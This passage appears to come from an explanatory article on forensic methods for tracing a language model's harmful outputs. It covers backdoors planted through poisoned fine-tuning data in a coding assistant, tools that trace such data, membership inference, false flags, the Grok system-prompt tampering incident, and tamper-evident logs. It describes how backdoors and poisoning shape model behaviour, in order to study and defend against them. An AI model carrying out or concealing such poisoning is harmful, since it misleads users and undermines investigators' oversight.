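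They poisoned 10% of the training data in each of their image backdoor tests, far more than an attacker needs against a language model. Splitting the data into two clusters is much less likely to isolate a group as small as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

### Tracing unsafe code to fine-tuning data

The company investigating the coding assistant could use CodeTracer, which was designed for almost exactly this situation (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026, *Beware What You Autocomplete*). It needs the fine-tuning data and the reported exchange, but no gradients. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour in a way that doesn't depend on variable names or formatting. A second model retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code. The first model then checks each file for the same unsafe logic.

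The tests covered eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, using 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while the older *Poison Forensics* system missed between 17% and 89% in the same tests. However, CodeTracer's designers ran the comparison, and *Poison Forensics* was built for classifiers. CodeTracer also worked when the unsafe logic was spread over several pieces of code that were each harmless alone. Each trace cost about $0.33.

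In one test, CodeTracer also wrongly flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. Deleting every flagged file would do the company almost no harm, but accusing the people who wrote them would be wrong in most cases.

CodeTracer looks for similar behaviour and does not measure influence, so an innocent programmer's file with the same flaw may look just like a planted one. To test whether the flagged files caused the behaviour, the company has to remove them and see if the backdoor disappears. When Gao and colleagues did so, the attacks' success rate fell to 3% or less. Their method also assumes that a backdoor caused the report, so the company would have to rule out other causes first.

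### Matching an answer to the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a model's training data for word-for-word matches with passages in its answer. It was applied to OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. For the version with 32 billion weights, these data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. The system takes around 4.5 seconds to find matches for an average answer of about 450 tokens.

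It can do this because it has built a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. Searching by repeatedly halving the list would take about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. The system keeps the longest and least common passages, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance.

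Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat a retrieved document as a cause of the answer. If the unsafe line from the coding assistant appears word for word in thousands of files, the match shows only that the line was available to learn. Nor does a missing match rule out the training data as the cause. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables and functions broke up the matching passages in longer pieces of code, and OLMoTrace often no longer ranked the true source first. It did better on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name.

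### Where attribution fails

Many outputs are not caused by any small set of training examples. If a model writes unsafe code 2% of the time because thousands of public files contain it, removing any one file from the training data changes almost nothing. An attribution method will still rank some file first, and an investigator who expects a single source may mistake that file for the cause, even if it is only slightly more influential than the rest.

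Missing data can also lead tracing to the wrong file. A tracing method can rank only the examples it receives, so if the company has deleted the poisoned files or a supplier has withheld them, a harmless file will rank first. Removing the top-ranked files and retraining would reveal the mistake, because the unsafe behaviour would remain. For a pretrained model, that check may take as much computation as the original training.

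Training a model in several stages makes it less clear what counts as the cause of a harmful output. Suppose a model learned to write unsafe code during pretraining, later training taught it to write safe code, and a final round of fine-tuning undid that training. Removing either the original examples or the final ones might have prevented the harmful answer. The influence formula is also derived on the assumption that the weights minimize a single training loss, which is false when each stage used different data and a different objective.

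Poisoned training data may also have no visible connection to the behaviour it causes, as in subliminal learning, so CodeTracer and OLMoTrace would have nothing to match. Gradient-based methods could in principle find it, because they don't depend on what an example appears to be about, but their approximations may lose such a weak signal.

Different methods can also give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An investigator could guard against this by naming the method before seeing its results.

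### Membership inference

An outsider who can't see the training data may suspect a particular document, such as a public file known to contain planted code. *Membership inference* is a way to estimate whether a text was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low.

Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, works poorly on individual texts. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that existing methods barely beat guessing in most settings. They give two reasons. A language model is trained on a huge number of texts, only a few times each, so no single text affects it much. Training texts are also hard to distinguish from other texts, because the training data may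 contain near copies of texts that were not themselves included.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* by combining weak evidence from many paragraphs, across whole documents and collections of documents. This could help a publisher with a large archive much more than an investigator with one suspicious file.

More evidence doesn't solve the problem raised by Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. A convincing test needs a known false positive rate, which here means the chance of the same result from a model trained without the text:

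$$\Pr\big[\text{test says "trained on } x\text{"}\;\big|\;\text{trained without } x\big]$$

To estimate how often a test would wrongly conclude that a model was trained on a text, an outsider would have to train models without that text, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money. Comparing the text with newer texts that the model can't have seen is not a substitute, because the newer texts mention different events and may be harder to predict for that reason alone. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts fails too, because other websites may have quoted the article, and a model could learn its wording from them without training on the article itself.

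Zhang and colleagues describe sounder tests that require preparation. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it, and later compare the model's loss on that number with its loss on 9,999 other random numbers. If the article had no effect on the training, the inserted number would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would have the lowest loss only once in 10,000 cases. If the test counts any of the lowest $k$ ranks among $N$ numbers as a positive, its false positive rate is at most $k/N$, and it doesn't require retraining the model.

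An attacker has no reason to add such a number to poisoned files. Another sound test is to get the model to reproduce a long passage of the text, which would be very unlikely by chance. This is more promising for backdoors, since Microsoft's scanner showed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. But proving that a file was in the training data doesn't prove that it caused the harmful answer.

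### From a training file to a person

Suppose the company removes the files CodeTracer flagged, fine-tunes the model again, and finds that the unsafe answers fall back to 2%. It has traced the behaviour to those files, but it still doesn't know which of them were planted or who planted them.

Each further step requires evidence from outside the model. A record of where the company downloaded a file may lead to an account on a code-sharing site, and the site may have a record of the network address the account used. But the account's owner may have copied the code innocently, or an attacker may have taken over the account. Shan and colleagues also warn of *false flags*, in which an attacker crafts a misclassification that leads investigators to blame an innocent data supplier. CodeTracer has a related weakness because it depends on the honesty of the person who reported the harmful answer.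 Both papers recommend that a person review the evidence.

The link to a participant is more direct in *federated learning*, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their model updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLForensics, a system that traces a poisoning attack to the participants responsible. Here too, a participant is a device or an account, and someone other than its owner may have been controlling it.

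In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. Users could see the change in its behaviour but couldn't tell what had caused it. xAI then announced that somebody had bypassed its normal review and made an unauthorised modification to Grok's system prompt, and it began publishing the chatbot's system prompts. This account fits the sudden start of the behaviour, but it came from the operator, and xAI didn't publicly name the person responsible or explain their motive.

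### Records that an investigation needs

A useful log entry for the coding assistant would contain everything the model received, the answer, the sampling settings, the version of the system prompt and a hash of the weights. If the entry also included the random seed, the company could often reproduce the exact answer, although small differences in how processors round numbers can prevent this. Without a record of everything the model received, the company couldn't run the test in which it removed one file at a time.

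For the training data, the company needs a *provenance record*, which lists each file's source, collection date, and hash, and the training runs that used it. The hash identifies the version the company collected, since the public copy may have changed. Shan and colleagues note that responsibility can be assigned only if these records are accurate and resistant to tampering, which they describe as an open problem.

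The developer can also digitally sign the hash of each approved model. Customers and investigators can then check that nobody has altered the weights since, although a model trained on poisoned data can also have a valid signature.

Operators may have reasons to alter their own logs after an incident. To make changes detectable, each entry can include a hash of the one before it, and the operator can regularly give the latest hash to an independent party. Changing an old entry would then cause a mismatch in the hashes. This method can't detect an entry that was false from the start. Detailed logs also contain users' private conversations and code, so keeping them longer helps investigators but increases the harm if they leak.

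The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so an ordinary coding assistant would probably not be covered. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide them and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For most high-risk systems, the Act does not specifically require the logs to include the system prompt or a hash of the weights, so a log that meets the legal minimum may not have enough detail to distinguish a changed prompt from altered weights.
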